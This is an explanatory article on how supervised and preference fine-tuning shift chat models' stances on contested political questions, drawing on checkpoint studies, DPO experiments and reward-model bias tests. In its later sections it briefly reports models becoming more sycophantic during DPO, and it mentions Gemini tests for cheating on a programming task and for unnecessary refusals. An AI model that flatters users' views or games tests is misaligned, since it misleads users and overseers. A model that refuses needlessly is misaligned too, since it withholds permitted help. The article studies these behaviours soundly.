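# How preference fine-tuning changes the stances language models take on contested questions

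## How chat models are made and how their stances are measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Developers turn the model into a chat assistant by training it further, first on example answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. Training on these judgements is called preference fine-tuning. It is partly why assistants follow instructions and rarely produce abuse. It can also change the answers they give to contested questions, which are questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ, so there is no agreed answer to grade against.

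Whether euthanasia should be legal is a contested question. A chat model's answer may support legalization, oppose it, stay neutral or describe both sides, and each of these counts as a stance. These stances matter because hundreds of millions of people get answers to political questions from chat models, according to Timoneda (2026) in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*.

### From text predictor to assistant

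A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the question "Should euthanasia be legal?", a base model continues the document, perhaps with a newspaper column in favour, a forum post against, or the next question on an exam paper. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, give a theoretical reason to expect this variety. The training objective pushes the model to produce each kind of reply about as often as it follows the question in the training text. The match is loose, and people who write about euthanasia online aren't a random sample of the population, but a base model's answers should at least be mixed.

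Nobody wants a model's answers to factual questions to reflect the full mix of what people believe. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have learned that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. So developers select the answers they want from everything the model could produce. This reason for selecting answers doesn't apply to euthanasia, because nobody can show which answer is correct. The training steps are nonetheless the same for both kinds of question.

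The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts paired with example answers and train the base model to make those answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account, and it describes OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for this step, with answers that the contractors wrote. The model learns from these answers to reply to a question rather than follow it with another question, and it can also learn what kind of reply to give. A contractor who meets a prompt about euthanasia, for example, has to argue a side, set out several, or decline, and the model is trained to imitate that choice.

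The next step is to collect comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues took about 33,000 prompts, had their models generate between four and nine answers to each, and asked contractors to rank them, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time across all kinds of prompt. Contested questions were a small part of the data that shaped the method. The contractors also ticked boxes for whether an answer "expresses opinion" or "expresses moral judgment", but these were among the categories that came up too rarely to show a significant difference between models.

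A reward model then learns to reproduce the contractors' rankings. It is a language model altered to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number, or score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers matches the probability that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring one. Under the usual formula, a gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance and a gap of zero to a 50% chance. Adding ten points to every answer about euthanasia would change nothing, because only the gaps matter. If contractors tend to rank a careful survey of the arguments above a flat "yes", the survey gets the higher score. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the make-up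 of the rating group can shape the chat model's later output.

In the last step of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the SFT model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. No human looks at these answers. The objective rewards high scores but subtracts a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving away from the SFT model. A coefficient called beta sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. For the euthanasia question, the result therefore depends both on how the reward model scores the different stances and on how often the SFT model already produced each of them.

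Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the model that training started from. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs less computation because it doesn't require generating new answers during training.

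Recent pipelines follow the same outline with different data. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, along with the data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. The ordinary chat version was trained with SFT on about 2.15 million prompts and DPO on about 260,000. Few of the preferences came directly from people. For many pairs, the team took the "preferred" answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the "rejected" one from a very small model of the same family (Qwen3 0.6B), without anyone judging either answer. For others, a GPT model judged the answers, and the team used the worst as the rejected one to increase the contrast. A pair of answers to a euthanasia prompt in such data shows how a strong model's answer differs from a weak one's, which may or may not include a difference in stance.

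Olmo 3 then adds a stage that InstructGPT lacked, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics and coding problems. A program cannot check a stance on euthanasia this way, but the stage can still affect that stance because the training mix includes general chat. Timoneda notes that when developers turn the trained model into a product, they may add a system prompt with instructions on political topics, a classifier that blocks requests, or a filter that alters answers. They disclose only part of what they add, so an outsider usually cannot tell which part of the system produced a given reply.

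### Why comparing a base model with its chat version is not enough

Comparing a base model's answer to the euthanasia question with that of the chat model released under the same name does not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. The chat model has also been through SFT, and often through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from each stage. For some models, such as Qwen3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues note that the comparison is impossible because no base version has been released.

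The remedy is to test the checkpoints, the saved copies of a model after each stage, where developers have released them. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for the open models OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, but has only the first and last checkpoints for Qwen3 8B. The order of the stages varies by model. OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning; Apertus went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, then a final alignment stage. One line of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which comes close to a control condition.

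Comparisons between checkpoints also need care. Ettinger and colleagues began the SFT of their chat version from a model that had already had SFT for step-by-step reasoning, so the difference between their base and "SFT" checkpoints reflects two rounds of SFT. They also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of base training. A 2025 base model is therefore not quite the pure reflection of internet text that the theory describes, and a small difference between it and the chat version may mean that some of the shaping happened during base training.

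### Three ways to obtain a stance distribution

Because a language model samples its words at random, a single answer is weak evidence of its stance. Researchers therefore try to measure a stance distribution, which is either the share of each stance across many sampled answers or the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. They have three main ways of doing this.

The method that takes the least computation is to pose the question as multiple choice and read the probabilities of the option letters. If "A" stands for legal and "B" for illegal, one pass through the model gives the whole distribution. But a chat model may not begin its reply with a letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter with the written answer on 414 survey questions about public issues, each posed ten times with the options shuffled. In Meta's Llama 2 chat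 models, the two disagreed in 66% of cases for the smallest model and 13% for the largest. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The top letter also changed easily with the prompt. When the prompt included a made-up example ending in "Answer: C", the largest model's top letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction without the example.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that results also depend on how a model is asked to express a distribution. They told a model the odds of a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from the odds in the prompt, but it came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the odds as percentages. The same held for opinions. When GPT-4 was asked to reproduce the survey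 answers of particular groups, its error on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) was 0.55 when the researchers read option probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.36.

Stated percentages measure something different from option probabilities, even though they appear to perform best. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, treat stated percentages as a record of what a model has learned about a group's opinions, and option probabilities as a record of what it would answer. When they asked three models to predict a group's views, the two measures gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey. A model that can report that 60% of Canadians favour some law may still give the same answer every time. What a model answers matters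 more for the study of stances, so stated percentages are best treated separately.

The second way is repeated sampling, which means asking the question many times and counting the choices. This observes behaviour directly, but the results are noisy. With 30 draws, the estimate of a true 50% share is typically off by about nine percentage points; with 100 draws, by about five. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. For single-letter answers, a split of 50, 30 and 20% at temperature 1 becomes roughly 57, 28 and 15% at temperature 0.7. At temperature zero the model gives its top option every time, which hides any spread in its answers.

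Neither method shows what a model writes when it isn't given options. To measure that, researchers let it answer freely and have a second model, the judge, classify the text. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) drew 550 questions from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The tested model answered each question five times at temperature 0.7, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o, given the question, answer and topic, then classified the answer as support, neutral or oppose. The researchers kept the judge's probabilities for the three labels, averaged them over the five answers, and then averaged over the questions on each topic.

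Two of the authors checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases. This is good evidence that the labels are reproducible, but it is less clear that they separate the right things. The judge's instructions define neutral as neither supporting nor opposing the topic, or avoiding a stance on it, so a refusal to discuss euthanasia, an even-handed essay, and a declared "I am undecided" all count as neutral. If an essay takes a side only in its last paragraph, the 256-token limit may cut that part off. Because the method averages the judge's probabilities, a 50/50 result can come from two opposite answers or from two answers that the judge classified with low confidence.

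### Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The two main measures are entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the possible stances, and Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. As an invented example, suppose a model answers the euthanasia question as follows before and after fine-tuning.

| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Entropy (bits) |
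|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.485 |
| After | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.922 |

Entropy is the sum, over all stances, of each stance's share times the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. It is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits before fine-tuning and 0.332 + 0.332 + 0.258 = 0.922 bits after. It would be zero if the model took the same stance every time, and the maximum for three stances is 1.585 bits. The answers were as varied as if the model had chosen among 2.8 equally likely stances before fine-tuning and 1.9 after.

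The divergence is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies. The averaged distribution is 30% support, 20% oppose and 50% neutral, with an entropy of 1.485 bits (the same three shares as before, in another order). The average of the two original entropies is 1.204 bits, so the divergence is 0.282 bits (rounded only at the end). Identical distributions would give 0, and distributions with no stance in common would give 1. Someone who sees the stance of one answer and has to guess whether it came from the model before or after fine-tuning learns on average 0.282 of the one bit needed to be certain.

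Entropy can stay the same when the majority changes sides, so a study that reports only entropy would miss such a reversal. Swapping support and oppose in the first row, for example, leaves the entropy at 1.485, while the divergence between the original and the swapped version is 0.036. The units of published figures also need checking. Some papers, including one by Sorensen and colleagues, report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence (0.531 here), and some use natural logarithms, which make both entropy and divergence about a third smaller.

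How varied a model's answers appear also depends on how they are measured. In Liu and colleagues' World Values Survey data, people's answers had an average entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the models' stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for their option probabilities. The same models therefore look more varied than people when measured by stated percentages, but much less varied when measured by option probabilities. A claim that fine-tuning has narrowed a model's answers is only as reliable as the match between the methods used before and after fine-tuning.

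### Lean, spread, firmness and willingness

People discussing a model's "bias" or "opinion" tend to conflate four properties that can change separately. The lean is the side that prevails on average. In the table, it is 20 percentage points towards support before fine-tuning and zero after. Entropy measures the spread, which doesn't depend on which side the answers favour.

Firmness is how strongly a single answer states its position, and the stance distribution does not measure it. "Euthanasia should plainly be legal" and "on balance, a narrow law seems defensible" both count as support, so a model could move from always writing the second to always writing the first without any change in its stance distribution. The judge's probabilities do not measure firmness either, since they reflect the judge's confidence in the label.

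Willingness is whether the model takes up the question, and it is the easiest to overlook in the calculations. If 60 of the 80 neutral answers in every 100 after fine-tuning were refusals, a researcher who discarded refusals as missing data would keep 40 answers: 10 in support, 10 opposed and 20 neutral. Their entropy is 1.5 bits, slightly above the figure before fine-tuning, so the model would seem to have lost no variety. Timoneda therefore scores engagement and stance separately, and also counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal. Bhatia and colleagues would count that answer as neutral. Both choices are defensible, but the two studies' figures for "neutrality" and "refusal" cannot be compared without recoding.

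### Three kinds of pluralism

These numbers don't show whether a change is an improvement. That depends on how a model should serve people who disagree, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three answers.

Under Overton pluralism, a model sets out the whole range of reasonable views in a single response. On euthanasia, it would present the case for legalising it, the case against, and the case for allowing it only in terminal illness. Somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user requests it. If asked for the view of a Catholic hospital chaplain, it would give an argument the chaplain would recognise. The risks are stereotyping and the choice of which perspectives to permit. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers across samples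 match the views of a population. If 60% of a country's adults support legal euthanasia, so do 60% of the model's answers. This requires specifying a population, and it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion.

Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy all three kinds of pluralism, and they say Overton and distributional pluralism are likely to conflict. For example, suppose the population splits 50, 30 and 20%, as the invented model did before fine-tuning. The move to 80% neutral then clearly reduces distributional pluralism. If the neutral answers survey the arguments well, the move also increases Overton pluralism, because most users previously saw only one side. If the neutral answers are refusals, the move reduces both kinds of pluralism, even though the entropy and divergence are the same. The table does not measure steerable pluralism, because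 the question named no perspective. A model that stays neutral by default may still argue either side well on request, or may have lost the ability.

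## Which training stage sets a model's stances

Released checkpoints show when a model's stances changed but rarely why, because developers change the data, the algorithm and the length of training between stages. Bhatia and colleagues therefore trained four base models themselves (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion), first with SFT and then with preference fine-tuning, and saved checkpoints along the way. They tested each checkpoint with their 550 questions, again using GPT-4o as the judge. They concluded that SFT largely sets a model's stances and that preference fine-tuning on popular datasets rarely changes them. Their results support the first claim well, but the second holds only on some topics.

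They describe each change with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability over a training stage, so a rise in support from 0.40 to 0.55 is a drift of +0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.09 means that the model had nearly completed the shift after 9% of the training steps.

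### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, Bhatia and colleagues compared two public datasets. WildChat contains conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, and they trained on an English split of about 256,000 examples. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples, and they trained on about 47,000 of the generated pairs. They searched each dataset for examples close in meaning to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify those too. By this estimate, 72.3% of the relevant WildChat data was neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca data was supportive.

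The models moved towards the data they imitated. These are the drifts for the smaller Llama model on four of the topics:

| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Immigration | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Climate action | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
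| Death penalty | −0.17 | +0.48 | −0.31 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Training on WildChat made neutral answers more common on all 11 topics in all four models, by between 0.10 and 0.76, and the drift time was always 0.09. A WildChat run lasted about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so they could not have detected a shift much earlier. Training on Alpaca had a weaker effect. Support never rose by more than 0.23, and in the larger Qwen model it fell on five of the 11 topics.

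Sample answers suggest why fine-tuning on Alpaca changed stances less than fine-tuning on WildChat. Asked whether to "close the gates" and stop immigration, the smaller Qwen base model already argued that immigrants enrich a country, as did its Alpaca version. The WildChat version said that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then summarised both sides.

SFT has this effect because, like base training, it pushes the model to match the proportions in its data. If 72% of the example answers to such questions are neutral, a model that fits the data perfectly is neutral 72% of the time.

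Despite this result, preference fine-tuning may still contribute to neutral answers. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often declined to take a position. GPT-3.5 had been through RLHF, so a model that learns to imitate its answers during SFT may pick up the effects of another developer's preference fine-tuning.

### Preference fine-tuning on ordinary data

The researchers then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimisation). SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a set margin.

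Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal. One way to check this is to compare the change in neutral answers with the change that SFT on WildChat had produced in the smaller Llama model.

| Topic | SFT on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

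"Minimal" fairly describes the change on abortion but not on climate action, where SimPO removed almost all of the neutrality that SFT had added and raised support by 0.27. PPO removed nearly three quarters of it and raised support by 0.20. The researchers also write that DPO caused slightly more change than the other two methods, but in these figures that is true only of abortion.

All nine changes after SFT are towards fewer neutral answers. This is weak evidence about preference data in general, because it comes from one dataset and a model that SFT had made unusually neutral. But it shows that preference fine-tuning does not always push a model towards neutrality. Bhatia and colleagues found similarly small changes on abortion with HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

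### The value gap

In their view, the drifts are small because the two answers in a typical pair take much the same stance. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in popular preference datasets often differed in style or tone but had nearly identical stance distributions. They call the difference in stance between the two answers the value gap.

Suppose both answers in a pair survey the arguments about euthanasia, and the preferred one is better organised. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer, which makes neutral surveys more likely, but it also lowers the probability of the other, which makes them less likely. These effects on stance roughly cancel, so the model mainly learns to organise its answers.

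To test this, they built a dataset with a wide value gap. They collected 9,453 prompts on their topics and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as preferred in one condition and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table gives the drift in the preferred stance on immigration, starting from the smaller Llama model after each kind of SFT.

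| SFT data and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca, support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca, oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

DPO changed the models' stances substantially, so preference fine-tuning can change stances when the paired answers differ in stance. The appendix to Bhatia and colleagues' paper shows that after training on answers that expressed opposition, opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. The main text mistakenly labels the 0.46 as a rise in support.

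They also say that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but only partly shifts it towards a rare one. This is to be expected, because multiplying the odds of a stance by ten raises its probability from 30% to 81%, but from 2% to only 17%. They instead argue that the training signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But DPO weights each pair by how far the model has moved from its reference, so all pairs have the same weight at the start of training.

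The pattern has exceptions. DPO made a rare stance dominant when it was used to train the WildChat version of the smaller Llama model to oppose abortion. Opposition rose by 90 percentage points, so it must have gone from at most 10% to at least 90%.

#### What beta does in DPO

A smaller beta in DPO is usually read as a weaker pull towards the reference model. For example, *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which describes training a model to argue like a political party, calls beta the "implicit KL-regularization strength". Bhatia and colleagues instead write that a smaller beta keeps the model closer to its reference.

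The formula supports the usual reading, since with a smaller beta the model must change more to reach the same confidence in the preferred answer. DPO treats the probability that one answer beats another as a logistic function of beta times the change in their log-odds since training began. For the preferred answer's probability to reach 90%, the model must multiply its odds against the rejected answer by 9 to the power of 1/beta. That factor is 81 when beta is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when beta is 0.1. These odds compare two whole answers of many tokens, so large factors are less extreme than they sound.

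Beta also scales each training update, so in a short run a small beta could produce less movement. The researchers may have observed this, but they report the test only as a chart, and their explanation of the result is mistaken. For PPO, they state the usual relationship, in which a smaller penalty allows larger drifts.

#### Why PPO and SimPO moved less

PPO hardly moved the WildChat models, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty keeping them near the SFT model. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the Alpaca runs used the same one, and in those runs training towards opposition raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on economic and social policy. The appendix lists identical drifts for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen, so one of the two sets must be a copying error, but at least one model moved that far under PPO.

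A possible explanation is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. The WildChat models mostly write neutral surveys, so PPO has few one-sided answers to reinforce. The Alpaca models take sides more often. DPO doesn't have this limitation because its dataset supplies both the preferred and the rejected answer. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, SFT also determines how much a later PPO stage can change a model's stances.

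The researchers suggested that the target margin limits SimPO's drift, but found that varying the margin made little difference. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is another possible explanation. They used the recommended settings for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The experiment therefore compares three standard recipes and can't show how much of the difference comes from the algorithms themselves.

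### Changing stances after they are set

If SFT sets stances, more SFT should be able to change them, even in a finished chat model. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) fine-tuned one version of gpt-3.5-turbo on text from left-leaning magazines and authors, along with left-leaning answers that gpt-3.5-turbo had written, and a second version on right-leaning equivalents. Each dataset had between 30,000 and 35,000 snippets and about 7 million tokens, and training ran for only two epochs. On political orientation tests, each version moved in the intended direction. A third version, trained on 14,293 snippets (17.1 million tokens) that tried to integrate both perspectives, scored closer to the centre.

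Rozado's experiment shows how little data is needed to shift a model's politics, but it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning gave the original models their politics. He also tested five base models, which scored close to the centre. Their answers were often incoherent, though, and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by random choices, and he called the result inconclusive.

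Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how well each method can undo an existing lean. They used American survey questions on which the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans differ. They trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B by SFT on mixtures ranging from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones. After this training, the copies ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. The researchers then trained each copy again on new mixtures.

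A second round of SFT erased the effect of the first, and every copy became even-handed when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever its starting point. With DPO, a balanced mixture left each copy close to where it had started, and the most one-sided copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, no mixture restored balance from certain starting points.

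The objectives explain the contrast. SFT aims at the proportions in its data, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. DPO raises or lowers probabilities relative to the starting model, and when half the pairs favour each side, the pushes cancel and the original lean survives. In the terms of Bhatia and colleagues, the average value gap is zero even though every single pair has a wide one. (Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that training often exaggerated whichever side was the majority in the data.)

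A lean acquired during SFT was also harder to override than one acquired later. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried to override the preferences of models that had ended up leaning Republican. Among models trained in two stages, the attempt flipped 2% of answers if the model already leaned Republican after SFT, and 10% if it was neutral after SFT and acquired the lean in the later stage.

### Data with no visible stance

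Several results from 2026 suggest that a developer can only partly predict stance changes by reading the preference data, whereas the value gap explanation implies that reading it would be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user appears to believe. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO, although the preference data was neutral with respect to sycophancy. The increase was larger when the pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's than when a GPT model had judged the pairs. A difference between two models may therefore transfer to a third model even when no single pair shows it.

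Models can also pick up stances without preference pairs. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained smaller models on their opinionated models' answers to ordinary tasks. The smaller models picked up the opinionated models' leanings, even though the data contained no explicit opinion questions. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing SFT examples with an unwanted trait, such as expressing negative emotion, often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model.

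These findings are compatible with the value gap result, since DPO clearly moved stances much further when Bhatia and colleagues widened the gap. But they mean that a small gap in the data doesn't guarantee stable stances. Counting the stances in a dataset also misses whatever a model learns from the style and origin of the answers.

### What base training contributes

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left base training out of their study. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that much of a model's political direction is already present at that stage. They classified samples from the training data of three open models. In the main base-training data for Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1. The ratio was 6.28 to 1 in its SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in its DPO data, though political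 documents made up a smaller share of both than of the base-training data.

They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements, using 72 wordings of each and repeating each wording 30 times. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88. Most base models already showed this pattern, and it persisted through later training. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't establish that the documents caused the stances, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT creates a model's political stances from nothing.

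The two studies are easier to reconcile if we distinguish lean, meaning which side a model takes, from neutrality, meaning whether it takes a side at all. Ceron and colleagues mainly measured lean, because they calculated stances from the statements a model answered. Bhatia and colleagues found the largest drifts in neutrality. On abortion, for example, WildChat training reduced both support and opposition. Base training may therefore supply most of the lean, while SFT determines how often the model expresses it. The Alpaca results and Rozado's experiment show that SFT can also shift the lean.

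Developers can also intervene earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose base training included material based on a written constitution from the start. Those models ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the comparison models ranked learning and creativity highest. Introducing the material only midway through base training had little effect.

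### From small models to frontier systems

Small open models are good for establishing how training changes a model's stances because researchers can change only the data, repeat the run, and inspect every checkpoint, which outsiders can't do with a commercial system. Size made little difference within the range Bhatia and colleagues tested. On abortion, WildChat training raised neutrality by 0.73 in the smaller Llama model and by 0.76 in the larger. But both models are far smaller than frontier models, and they were trained on one SFT dataset followed by one preference dataset, a much simpler pipeline than developers now use.

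Fuller open pipelines give a mixed picture, partly because researchers have measured different behaviours.

- Attitudes to risk barely depend on the later stages. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports no systematic change from DPO or reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.
- On opinion questions, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports sycophancy of 79.6% after SFT and 81.8% after DPO in Olmo 3 7B. In Tülu 3 8B, another model with public checkpoints, it rose from 84.8% to 92.0%.
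- In the larger Olmo 3.1 32B, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that the effect of a user's stated stance on the model's agreement rose from 19 to 42 points at DPO.
- Measured bias in Olmo 3 7B roughly doubled at SFT, to 35.8%, and kept growing during DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026).

SFT accounts for much of the behaviour in these pipelines, but later stages add to it, sometimes substantially. None of the four measures is a stance distribution, so they test the claim about stances only indirectly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks a separate property, the variety of a model's outputs, through 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints.

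The closest evidence from a frontier system is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026. The interpretability team fine-tuned the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the remaining training stages. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly on tests that included moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. This surprised the team, and they warn against assuming it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

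Readers of the post raised objections that also apply to stances. One suggested that Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, so a developer with a stronger programme would get a different result. Another asked how the base models performed without SFT, since the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of base training.

Other developers aim their later training stages at values. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained for qualities such as safety, accuracy and helpfulness through SFT and reinforcement learning. Its developers scored answers with written rubrics, an AI judge and reward models calibrated to human judgements. If a rubric rewards even-handedness on political questions, the answers it ranks high and low will differ in stance, and the value gap will be wider than in UltraFeedback. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*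 also finds that recent frontier models resist leading questions in a way that no stage of the open pipelines produces. This suggests that frontier developers use a training step the open pipelines lack.

The findings from small models are therefore a poor guide to how much each stage contributes in a frontier system. Asking the SFT-only and production versions of Gemini contested questions would directly measure how much the later stages contribute, but Google DeepMind's tests included no such questions.

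## Which views reward models and raters favour

Preference fine-tuning changes a model's stances when the answers that win comparisons take different stances from those that lose. In the last step of RLHF, the reward model's scores determine which answers win. Developers want these scores to track quality, but the scores can also favour some views over others. This bias can come from the raters and their instructions, the comparisons, or the pretrained model that the developer turns into a reward model.

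### How a quality score comes to carry a view

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a rater will pick, and its training doesn't distinguish answers picked for their quality from answers picked because the rater agrees with them. Suppose raters compare equally well-written answers about euthanasia, one in favour and one against, and pick the one in favour 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the answer in favour 0.41 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). A language model trained to raise that score then gains 0.41 points by switching from against to in favour, however well or badly it argues.

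Reward models can also score features that nobody meant to reward. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model before and after its developers trained it on HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dialogues for 19 features, two intended (helpfulness and harmlessness) and 17 incidental, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score. Harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to +2.09, so the training largely worked as intended, but eloquence still added 0.81 points afterwards.

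In 26% of the pairs, the trained reward model also gave the higher score to the answer that raters had rejected. Some of these pairs were probably ambiguous or mislabelled. Where the reward model's scores contradicted the raters' choices both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's choices matched the raters' only 34% of the time.

Reward models can amplify a slight bias in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that incidental stylistic features were over-represented among the preferred answers in a popular dataset, and that reward models trained on it often relied on those features more than human judgements warranted. If the same happens with political content, a small majority of raters favouring one view could produce a disproportionately large gap in reward scores.

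### Whose views score highest

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of political lean in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic and in a similar style. They scored the statements with three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The largest model showed the largest gap, but the three also differed in data and method, so size may not be the reason.

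The reward models' political lean depended on the topic. In the researchers' regression, left-leaning statements on climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, while on taxation right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher. These figures pool reward models with different scales, so the direction is more informative than the size. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the statements, may also have argued one side better than the other.

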